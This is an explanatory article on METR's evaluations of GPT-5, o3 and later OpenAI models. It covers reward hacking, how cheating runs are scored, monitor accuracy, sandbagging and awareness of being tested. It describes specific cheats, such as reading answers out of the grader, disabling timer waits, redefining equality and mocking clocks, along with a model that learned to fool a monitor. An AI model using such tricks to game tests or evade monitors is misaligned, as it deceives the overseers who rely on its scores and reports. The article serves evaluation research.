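# Reward hacking by GPT-5 in METR's August 2025 evaluation

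## What METR measures and why cheating affects it

In August 2025, OpenAI released the GPT-5 family of language models, and the evaluator METR published its assessment of the family's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. This model writes out its thinking before it acts or answers. METR gave it software and AI research tasks to find out how much it could do without human help. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that an automated review of the model's reasoning on these tasks "detected many cases of the model cheating".

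METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. It runs on donations, though the companies whose models it tests have given it model access and usage credits. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it had not accepted payment from frontier labs for evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which reports the company's safety tests, describes METR's three weeks of work as an evaluation of risks from autonomy, such as a model greatly speeding up AI research or keeping itself running outside anyone's control. METR's main measure of such risks is the time horizon, which is how long a task can get before the model starts to fail at it.

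### The tasks

METR staff described the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 tasks from three suites. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 of them, in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The easiest, such as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, take a person about a minute, and the longest take around 30 hours. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes about 56 minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies to run 30 times faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours.

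RE-Bench adds seven hard problems in AI research engineering, and METR rates each at eight hours. One is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model. Another is to recover as much of the lost performance as possible in a model whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside it) are in the wrong order. The remaining 66 tasks, SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), are single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. METR wrote them to measure models too weak for anything longer, and they matter little for GPT-5.

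Code inside the task environment scores every attempt. On most HCAST tasks, an attempt either passes or fails. RE-Bench tasks have a continuous score, such as running time or prediction error, which METR converts into a pass or a fail using the average score of human experts who worked for seven to nine hours as the threshold.

This kind of scoring leaves room for cheating. The scoring code checks the result and mostly ignores how the program got it, so a program that returns the right numbers very quickly passes whether it calculated them or copied them from the grader. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* points out that on RE-Bench the model can also read the entire scoring function.

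### What METR counts as reward hacking

METR uses "reward hacking" and "cheating" interchangeably. Its June 2025 post on recent frontier models describes AI systems that get impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup, without solving the actual problem. In its evaluation of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating more formally as improving performance on the evaluation by exploiting bugs in its environment, or by using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints.

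Under that wording, a run can count as cheating even if no bug is involved. METR (2025) had already broadened the term this way in MALT, a collection of labelled runs, where "generalized reward hacking" covers attempts to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. In one example, the model has to make a fine-tuning script run faster while still training a model, but it creates a link to the reference model and presents that as the trained result. In another, the instructions forbid training on hand-written answers, but the model writes sample answers to train on.

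Any count of cheating runs includes some judgment calls. One RE-Bench task asks for a language model built from a small set of permitted operations, and models often use forbidden ones. METR left this task out when it looked at reward hacking, because it could not tell whether a model had learned a trick or forgotten the instruction. In a task about programming contests, the model often wrongly assumes that the answers are stored somewhere it can reach and writes code to read them. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking even though there were no answers to read, because the behavior looked like something that cheating during training might have instilled.

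The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a developer scores a model's attempts at many tasks and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. During METR's tests, the model receives no reward for its score, and METR does not train it on the outcome. METR attributes the cheating to earlier training, where cheating brought higher reward, and says the habit carries over because the tests resemble the training tasks. On this view, a cheating run is evidence about what training taught the model.

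That seems plausible to METR, but it depends on the training tasks being similar to the test tasks, which METR can only presume. In its June 2025 post, METR also allows that a model may treat the tests as a game where unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity tasks that call for hacking anyway. METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation notes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. So the test conditions probably also account for some of the behavior.

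### From runs to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human working time, not how long a model can work by itself, and that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

To measure how long tasks take, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt them in the same environment as the models, with bonuses for success and speed. It records their screens to prevent cheating. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times), which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. When a task has no successful human attempt, researchers estimate its length, as they did for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks.

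Next the model attempts each task, about eight times in the original paper, and the share of passes is its success rate on that task. METR then sets success rates against the *logarithm* of task length. On a logarithmic scale every doubling is the same distance, so the step from one hour to two is as wide as the step from four to eight. Through these points METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from nearly 100% success on very short tasks down towards zero on very long ones:

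$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The values of *h* and *β* are specific to the model. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and fails most probable.

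HCAST and SWAA contain families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight in the fit by the square root of its family's size. A task from a family of sixteen therefore has a quarter of the weight of a task with no others in its family.

With *h* and *β* in hand, the horizon for any other success rate follows. METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, gives the general formula:

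$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80% success, the bracket equals one quarter. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and the ratio between them depends only on the slope.

### GPT-5's curve

METR published a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes for GPT-5. Both appear in its report on a successor model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Two points are enough to determine a curve of this form, so the reconstruction below uses only these published numbers and is not fitted to METR's data.

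It is easiest to work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, because on that scale the logistic curve becomes a straight line. At 137 minutes the odds are 1 to 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 26 minutes the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.39. Getting from 26 minutes to 137 takes about 2.4 doublings, so the log-odds fall by 1.39 / 2.4, or about 0.58, each time the task doubles in length. (In the formula above, that makes *β* about 0.83.)

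The line also gives success rates for other task lengths. A one-hour task is 1.19 doublings shorter than 137 minutes, which gives log-odds of 0.69 and a success rate of 67%. An eight-hour task is 1.81 doublings longer, which gives log-odds of −1.05 and a success rate of 26%.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's implied success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 26 minutes | 80% (published) |
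| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% (published) |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The curve slopes gently. On it, GPT-5 fails about one in seven tasks that take a person 15 minutes, but passes a quarter of those that take a full working day.

The percentages are averages over tasks that differ a lot. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The fitted curve's slope is also probably a little too shallow. METR found in 2026 that its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which flattened all the curves slightly, and the two GPT-5 figures date from before the correction.

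### Why a few false successes can move the estimate

The long end of the curve is based on very few tasks. METR (2026) counted only 14 tasks of eight hours or more among the original 170, and about half of those are from RE-Bench. Even the larger suite METR announced in January 2026 has no task over 30 hours, so beyond that point the curve is extrapolated from its assumed shape.

The test set also has few tasks of medium length. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, counted 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which GPT-5's 50% point falls, and argued that one or two extra successes there would raise a model's horizon significantly. Its example is Anthropic's older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed roughly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but received a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes. It attributes the low figure to the model failing every task of two to four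 hours, of which the critique counted six. In the replies, METR staff disputed other parts of the argument, particularly the suggestion that choosing a logistic curve produces the steady growth in horizons. But one of the original paper's co-authors agreed about the shortage of tasks, putting it near the top of the ways people overrate or misinterpret the measure.

Cheating affects the estimate mainly through long tasks. A false success on a one-minute task changes the fit very little, because the reconstructed curve already predicts about 98% success there. The curve predicts only 26% success on an eight-hour task, so a false success there changes the fit more. The whole curve can shift to the right, or it can flatten while the short end stays roughly where it was. Either change moves the 50% point towards longer tasks.

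A small number of cheating runs could shift GPT-5's measured time horizon. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose cheating raised its success rate on eight-hour tasks from 26% to 40% and left one-hour tasks at 67%. A straight line in log-odds through those two points would cross 50% at about 220 minutes, up from 137. The 80% horizon would drop from 26 minutes to about 16, because the line would be flatter. If all 14 of the long tasks took exactly eight hours and the model attempted each one eight times, about 16 false passes out of 112 runs would be enough to cause this change. METR's real fit uses all the tasks, with weights, so the actual change would differ.

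Changes to the task list have moved METR's estimates by comparable amounts without any cheating. When METR removed seven tasks it considered faulty, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by about 28%. On the larger suite of January 2026, GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214, mostly because of the different tasks and random variation between runs. For Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR traced nearly all of that drop to RE-Bench, which by then contributed only five tasks. METR judged the model's high scores on those tasks legitimate, but false passes on them would have raised the horizon just as much.

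## What the GPT-5 evaluation recorded

METR evaluated gpt-5-thinking for three weeks before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company shared all the key background information METR asked for. In some tests, METR could also read the model's reasoning traces, its written-out thinking.

METR's main conclusions were about catastrophic risk. It tentatively judged that gpt-5-thinking was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It also thought the model was unlikely to be capable of "rogue replication", which means acquiring the resources to run independently of humans and evading shutdown. METR did not expect the model to be able to strategically mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development. It thought these conclusions held with some margin, and would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3,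 OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to GPT-5.

These judgments rest partly on the time horizon. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, against 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. (The 2 hours 17 minutes used earlier is METR's later figure.) The 95% confidence interval ran from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR calculates these intervals by resampling task families, tasks and runs, and much of the width comes from the choice of tasks. METR uses the same tasks for every model, so the errors in different models' estimates are highly correlated, as it noted in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5's lead over o3 is therefore more certain than the wide interval suggests. But resampling does not correct for cheating runs that METR missed.

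For at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved, METR was confident that the failures reflected real limits of the model rather than faults in the tasks. So the suite still had some room to measure a stronger model.

### The public record on cheating

The system card says little about cheating in METR's tests beyond mentioning that METR's full report includes "examples of reward hacking and other misalignment". METR's progress report adds that AI review of the model's reasoning detected "many cases". In a later post on its monitoring methods, METR refers to "true reward hacking examples" from the GPT-5 evaluation, so at least some of the cases were not false alarms.

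This account is based on those documents, not on METR's full report. The documents describe none of the cheating runs and give no count or rate, so "many" might mean a large or small share of the runs.

### Sandbagging and test awareness

Cheating raises a model's score, so if METR misses some of it, the model looks more capable than it is and the risk assessment errs towards caution. Missing sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is more serious in an evaluation meant to rule out dangerous abilities, because the model could have one that its lowered scores don't reveal.

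METR ran a monitor based on o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, over 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. Neither OpenAI's system card nor METR's progress report connects this number to the "many cases" of cheating, so it can't be used as the denominator for a cheating rate.

People who read the traces found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach depending on the kind of evaluation it thought it was in. In one run it correctly named METR and the task, "Fix Embedding", the RE-Bench problem with shuffled embeddings. In other runs it guessed the wrong evaluation or the wrong organization.

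Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw something similar in its evaluations for OpenAI. GPT-5 often reasoned about what a typical evaluation looks like or what the grader wanted. In scenarios designed to provoke deception, it acted deceptively in roughly 4% of runs, and it was less likely to mention being evaluated in runs where it acted covertly. That could mean the model behaves better when it suspects a test, but Apollo treats the evidence as correlational, and the model still often schemed after considering that it might be under evaluation.

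It is hard to know how test awareness affects cheating, and METR's published findings on GPT-5 don't settle the question. A model that recognizes a test might cheat less, or it might cheat more because it treats the score as the only goal.

The clean result on sandbagging also has limits. METR acknowledged that it had not used rigorous countermeasures and that a sufficiently capable model could undermine the evaluation by sandbagging. It thought current models were probably far from being able to do this robustly and without detection. I think the 789-run review is decent evidence against blatant sandbagging but much weaker evidence against subtle sandbagging, which might look just like a weaker model doing its best.

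### What METR took on trust

METR also asked OpenAI about things METR could not observe. Among other things, OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that there had been "no direct training pressure" on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

The assurance about training pressure matters to anyone relying on reasoning traces. If a developer penalizes a model whenever a monitor catches it planning something bad, the model may learn to leave the plan out of its trace. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a small version of this problem, in which a model with 8 billion parameters could learn to fool a monitor based on the much larger GPT-4o when fine-tuned directly against it.

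The system card presents these answers as assertions from OpenAI and describes no independent check. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it received very similar assurances and wrote that it had "not independently verified these statements". The same is probably true of the GPT-5 answers, but the system card doesn't confirm this.

OpenAI reviewed METR's GPT-5 report for confidentiality and accuracy before publication, according to the company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Sample contract terms in the same post require outside testers to get written approval before they publish, and define the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

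How much this review affected the GPT-5 report is unclear. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material but would not approve the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But it noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

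### How METR finds cheating

METR's June 2025 post on reward hacking describes two ways of finding suspicious runs, both followed by human review. On RE-Bench, staff looked for unusually high scores. This catches cheating that worked but misses the many attempts that fail, which leave ordinary scores. After finding cheating in three families of tasks, METR therefore read every run by the model in those families and found far more examples.

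High scores don't help much in detecting cheating on HCAST, where an honest pass usually gets the same score as a dishonest one. For HCAST, METR used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a monitor and prompted it to look for cheating and estimate how likely it was to be intentional.

The monitor and the score check both flagged many runs that involved no cheating, so METR used them only to choose which runs people should read. Both also missed some cheating. When METR compared them on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), both found the same two cheating runs, the monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more.

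That makes five known cases. The score check found three and the monitor found four, with two found by both. If the two methods missed cases independently, a standard capture-recapture estimate would put the total at 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, meaning both methods missed one case. The numbers are tiny, and independence is doubtful because a subtle cheat could easily get past both methods. METR thought its counts might be a significant underestimate.

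Human review is easy when the model's output explicitly describes the cheat. Otherwise, the reviewer may need to know the task well and read the code closely to tell a clever optimization from a cheat. METR's page of time-horizon measurements describes its current procedure, which combines language models, keyword searches and manual flagging. Several people then check the flagged runs.

### Testing the monitors with MALT

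In October 2025 METR published MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), the collection of labelled runs that introduced the broader definition of reward hacking. It has 10,919 runs by 21 models, including 103 natural examples of reward hacking, in which nobody had prompted the model to cheat. METR used the manually reviewed part to measure how well monitors work.

The monitor reads a run in chunks, with the opening messages repeated each time for context, and gives a score from 0 (definitely no cheating) to 10 (definitely cheating). METR measures performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen cheating run higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The best monitor, GPT-5 itself, reached 0.96.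 The estimate for o4-mini ranged from 0.79 to 0.89.

METR has to choose a score above which it treats a run as suspicious, because AUROC doesn't determine how many runs a reviewer should read. It estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of around 5%, or about 39 false alarms across 789 honest runs. At this rate, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs, and 87% of the reward-hacking runs specifically.

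Even so, a flag is weak evidence by itself when cheating is rare. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 runs involve cheating. A monitor with these error rates would catch about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 50 honest runs. If 50 runs involved cheating, it would catch about 44 and wrongly flag about 48. (These rates are made up to show the arithmetic and are not estimates for GPT-5.)

In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, a monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them as reward hacking. Without that review, METR would have counted roughly twice as many cases.

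METR found that hiding the reasoning traces from the monitor made little difference to how well it detected reward hacking, although only a few runs were suitable for the comparison. METR reasons that an attempt to cheat has to appear in what the model does, usually in its code. Sandbagging may appear only in the reasoning, and hiding the traces did make the monitor worse at detecting it. Access to GPT-5's traces therefore probably helped METR more with sandbagging than with cheating, even though METR credits AI review of the reasoning with detecting many cases of cheating.

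Monitors can also miss cheating that is plainly visible in the code. In one MALT run, a model asked to make a program run faster changed the clock so that the scoring code would measure only a thousandth of the time that had passed. The o4-mini monitor gave the run a 0, and its written explanation specifically ruled out "mocking timers". Monitors in METR's recent evaluations also failed to flag a few obvious cases that METR found by other methods. METR considered the measured accuracy consistent with the number of true examples in the GPT-5 evaluation.

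The 87% figure may be optimistic for new models. METR found the natural examples through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so the test omits cheating that all three methods missed. MALT's table of runs also lists none by GPT-5, and a monitor that recognizes other models' cheating may not recognize GPT-5's. However, METR had put little effort into improving its prompts and thought that better monitors were possible.

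MALT cannot supply the missing GPT-5 rate either. Dividing 103 by 10,919 gives just under 1%, but METR warns that the frequencies in the collection do not meaningfully measure how often models cheat. They depend on which tasks produce unusual scores and which runs someone chose to review.

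## How cheating runs are scored and how far that moves the estimate

When reviewers confirm that a model succeeded in a run by cheating, METR scores the run as a failure.

METR counted successful reward hacks as failures for models tested before and after GPT-5. In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) wrote that METR treats them as "scoring 0". In November 2025, METR wrote in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that staff re-score an attempt by hand as a failure when cheating is unambiguous and makes the attempt look successful. METR called this its "standard methodology" in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

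METR's August 2025 progress report mentions GPT-5's cheating but not how METR scored it. That METR failed those runs too is a fairly safe inference from the dates. The Codex-Max report compares the two models' horizons directly and calls the newer model an on-trend improvement, which would make little sense if METR had scored their cheating differently. However, METR said in a June 2025 footnote that it regularly excludes successful reward hacks from its reported results. "Exclude" could mean failing the runs or discarding them, and those can give very different estimates.

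### Three ways to score the same runs

Suppose a model attempts a task six times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails honestly twice, and passes by cheating twice.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 2 out of 6 | 33% |
| Drop them | 2 out of 4 | 50% |
| Count them as successes | 4 out of 6 | 67% |

On GPT-5's reconstructed curve, a drop in success rate from 67% to 33% corresponds to a large increase in task length, from one hour to about five and a quarter hours.

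The aim is to estimate how often the model would have succeeded if it had worked honestly every time. If *q* is the chance that it would have solved the task honestly in a run where it cheated, its honest success rate is (2 + 2*q*) / 6. Scoring the cheating runs as failures assumes that *q* is 0, and scoring them as successes assumes that *q* is 1. Dropping them assumes that *q* is one half, which is the model's success rate in its honest runs.

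Setting *q* to 0 understates the model's ability if the model cheats on tasks it could have solved, because the estimate then also depends on whether the model follows the rules. A model that could solve every task but always cheated would appear unable to solve any.

Setting *q* to 1 is too generous when the cheat is easier than the task. Finding a hole in the scoring code can take skill, but the time a person needs to do the task doesn't measure that skill. If a task takes a person eight hours and the model copies the answer out of the grader, the model gets credit for an eight-hour task. The horizon then depends partly on how well METR secured its tasks.

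Dropping the cheating runs leaves the success rate unbiased only if the model is as likely to cheat when it would have succeeded as when it would have failed. A model that cheats mostly after getting stuck would have failed many of those runs, so dropping them makes its success rate too high. There is some evidence that difficulty matters. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), which covers the period to June, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them.

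Dropping cheating runs can also distort the curve fit. A task's weight doesn't depend on its number of runs, so if a model cheats in seven of its eight runs at a task, the one remaining run carries the weight of all eight. If it cheats in all eight, the task disappears from the data.

Scoring cheating runs as failures usually lowers a model's 50% horizon, but it can sometimes raise it. A failure on a very short task flattens the fitted curve, which can push the 50% point further out. The result therefore depends on which tasks the model cheats on as well as how often it cheats. When METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The effect was substantial only for Opus 4.6, which was closest to the limit of the task suite.

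### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the closest model to GPT-5 for which METR's figures show the effect of the scoring rule. Reviewers confirmed cheating in 14 of the 385 runs that the monitor checked. Marking those 14 as failures cut the 50% horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 10 hours to 6 hours.

Re-scoring fewer than 4% of the runs lowered the estimate by 28%. METR doesn't say which tasks the 14 runs came from, but an effect this large suggests that several were on long tasks, where a false pass moves the curve most.

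The way cheating runs are scored also affects how much better Codex-Max looks than GPT-5. METR's headline figure for Codex-Max is 2 hours 42 minutes, 18% above GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. If the cheating counted as success, Codex-Max would be 66% ahead, though that comparison would be lopsided if METR still counted GPT-5's cheating as failure. In a January post on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) said it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. An 18% lead falls in that range, while a 66% lead would look like real progress.

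METR's error bars don't include uncertainty about the scoring rule, because they are calculated from runs that METR has already scored. A 28% change fits within these error bars, which METR notes in the same post have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, but the change can still matter when comparing two models. Errors from the choice of tasks largely cancel in such a comparison, whereas an error in the treatment of cheating cancels only if both models gained about equally from it.

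METR also found errors in the other direction, where a model was marked as failing because the task was flawed. Staff read many failed runs by an earlier version of Codex-Max and identified seven problem tasks. Some had ambiguous instructions, and others required tools or access the agent lacked. Without these tasks, Codex-Max's horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's also rose by about 28%, which would put it at roughly 2 hours 55 minutes.

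METR called this procedure "highly biased" because staff had investigated only failures, so they would have missed any task that was broken in the model's favor. Removing only the tasks that hurt the model tends to raise the estimate.

METR also tried both changes together:

| Codex-Max's 50% horizon | All tasks | Without the 7 faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |
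| Cheating counts as success | about 3 h 48 min | about 5 h 15 min |

The most generous combination nearly doubles the headline figure, with a confidence interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. Removing the faulty tasks barely changes how Codex-Max compares with GPT-5, because both estimates rise by the same proportion. How counting the cheating runs would affect that comparison is unknown, because the Codex-Max report gives no matching figure for GPT-5.

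A better solution is to fix the task so the cheat no longer works. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because their descriptions were confusing, they were easy to reward-hack, or their scoring code had errors. Once METR closes a loophole, the model has to solve the task or fail, and nobody needs to guess *q*. But METR can only close the loopholes it knows about, and GPT-5.6 Sol found many in the revised suite.

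### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer.

METR published the results under all three treatments:

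| Treatment of Sol's cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating runs as successes made the time horizon about 1.4 times as long for Codex-Max and at least 24 times as long for Sol.

The number of cheating runs only partly explains how far the scoring choice moves Sol's estimate. Sol was also close to the limit of what the suite can measure. The revised suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has human completion times for only five of them. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, its success rate never falls to 50% within the suite, so its time horizon has to be extrapolated.

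An invented example shows how unstable the estimate can become. Suppose a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks and 42% of sixteen-hour tasks. A straight line in log-odds through those two points crosses 50% at about 11 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the sixteen-hour figure to 75% and leaves the one-hour figure unchanged, the crossing point moves to about 256 hours. At 80%, it moves to about 1,800 hours. That last increase of five percentage points on one group of tasks makes the horizon seven times as long, and there are no tasks above sixteen hours to test the extrapolation.

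Sol's cheating probably had a similar effect, because it affected the tasks that matter most. METR says that dropping the cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks. As a result, the interval for the 71-hour estimate is very wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. On its page of current measurements, METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the present suite, which applies to both the 71-hour and 270-hour figures. The 11.3-hour estimate is below 16 hours, but its interval extends well above that, and the estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating.

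Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a news report on the evaluation, placed the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, a more capable Anthropic model. That ranking holds only if the cheating counts as failure. If it counted as success, Sol would be more than twenty times ahead of Opus 4.6.

### Does failing these runs understate ability?

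METR's rule can make a model look less capable than it is, because a model that takes a shortcut may still be able to do the work. In a safety evaluation, underestimating a model's capability is more harmful than overestimating it, which is also why sandbagging is a concern.

METR answered this objection in its Codex-Max report. It considered it fair to score these runs as failures because it had re-scored only clear cases of cheating. It also argued that the choice did not change its conclusion about risk. Counting every successful cheat as a success and removing the seven faulty tasks would give a horizon of about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR said "still seems far from concerning".

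The first part of this reply shows that the model hadn't earned the pass but leaves open whether it could have. A model can clearly cheat on a task that it would have solved easily, and reading the transcript more carefully won't always show whether it would have. The best evidence would be honest attempts at the same task with the loophole closed.

The second part is stronger, at least for Codex-Max. METR's risk argument allowed for horizons of up to 20 hours, which it still considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. All of the Codex-Max estimates are well below 20 hours, and the upper end of the most generous interval, 17.4 hours, is also below it. METR also pointed out that agents tend to do worse in messy real-world settings than on benchmarks like its own, which adds some margin.

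The scoring rule matters more for METR's forecast for later models than for the model it evaluated, because the forecast is closer to the 20-hour limit of METR's argument. Starting from results that counted cheating as failure, METR projected a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times Codex-Max's headline figure. Multiplying the alternative estimates by five gives about 19 hours with cheating counted as success, and about 26 hours with the faulty tasks removed as well. This is only a rough check, since METR's projection resampled the data and estimated growth rates along with the horizon. A model with a horizon over 20 hours would fall outside METR's argument, but wouldn't necessarily be dangerous.

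For Sol, the second part of the reply mostly doesn't hold. The estimate is below 20 hours if cheating counts as failure and far above that under either alternative. Even when cheating counts as failure, the confidence interval extends to 40 hours. METR doesn't claim that its conclusion would be the same whichever estimate is used, and it couldn't support that claim.

Instead, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. That may well be right, since a 270-hour horizon based partly on extracted answers is poor evidence that Sol can complete 270-hour tasks without cheating. But the benchmark scores came from OpenAI, so they are less independent than METR's own tests,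 and the long-term trend is weak evidence of whether a new model has departed from it.

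## How GPT-5 compares with o3 and other reasoning models

METR has published far more about cheating by o3 than by GPT-5. In its June 2025 post, METR reported that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which works out to roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR had not measured how often other models cheat overall, but it had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models. It had noticed similar behavior in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in o1, an older OpenAI reasoning model.

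In one example, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer. o3's program searched the running scoring code for the correct answer and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it appeared to take almost no time. In another run, o3 redefined equality so that any comparison between its output and the correct answer came out true.

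METR offers several possible reasons for the gap between the two suites. On RE-Bench the model can read the whole scoring function, which makes the function easier to bypass and may also make the model more likely to try. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different agent software. METR's more thorough search of the RE-Bench runs could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. If METR's monitor had missed half of the HCAST cases, reward hacking would still be more than 20 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST.

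### The April figures for o3

Two months earlier, OpenAI had given a slightly different number in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, writing that METR had detected attempts at reward hacking in "roughly 1%" of all o3's task attempts, with large differences between tasks. On the RE-Bench task of speeding up a graphics-chip operation, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. The Decoder's report on the same evaluation, *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*, put the overall rate at 1% to 2%.

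METR's June post doesn't reconcile its figures with these, but the two sets are compatible. If o3 cheated in 0.7% of HCAST runs and 30% of RE-Bench runs, the combined rate would be 1% if RE-Bench supplied about 1% of all runs, and 2% if it supplied about 4%. Those shares are guesses chosen to make the numbers fit. The evaluations may also have used different checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) or counted different runs.

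### Whether o3 recognized its own cheating

METR ran two small experiments on o3 to find out whether it was cheating knowingly. In the first, METR asked o3 whether the plan for the graphics-chip cheat adhered to the user's intention. o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions matched what the user wanted.

The second experiment used the RE-Bench task of speeding up a fine-tuning script. METR added one of four instructions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

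With only 20 runs per prompt, these results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for a result of 14 out of 20 is about 48% to 85%, so a moderately helpful instruction could easily look useless. METR also notes that OpenAI's usage filter blocked some of its prompts. METR re-ran those, but if the filter blocked cheating runs more often than honest ones, the measured rates are too low.

METR concludes that o3 cheats because it is misaligned with the user's goals, and not because it fails to understand them. It contrasts o3 with an older AI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which had no general knowledge from which to work out what the game's designers intended. o3 can describe the undesirable behavior, explain why it is undesirable, and deny that it would ever do it. The people METR pays to attempt its tasks also have a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only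 one who had cheated in a comparable way. (People have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally sees that.)

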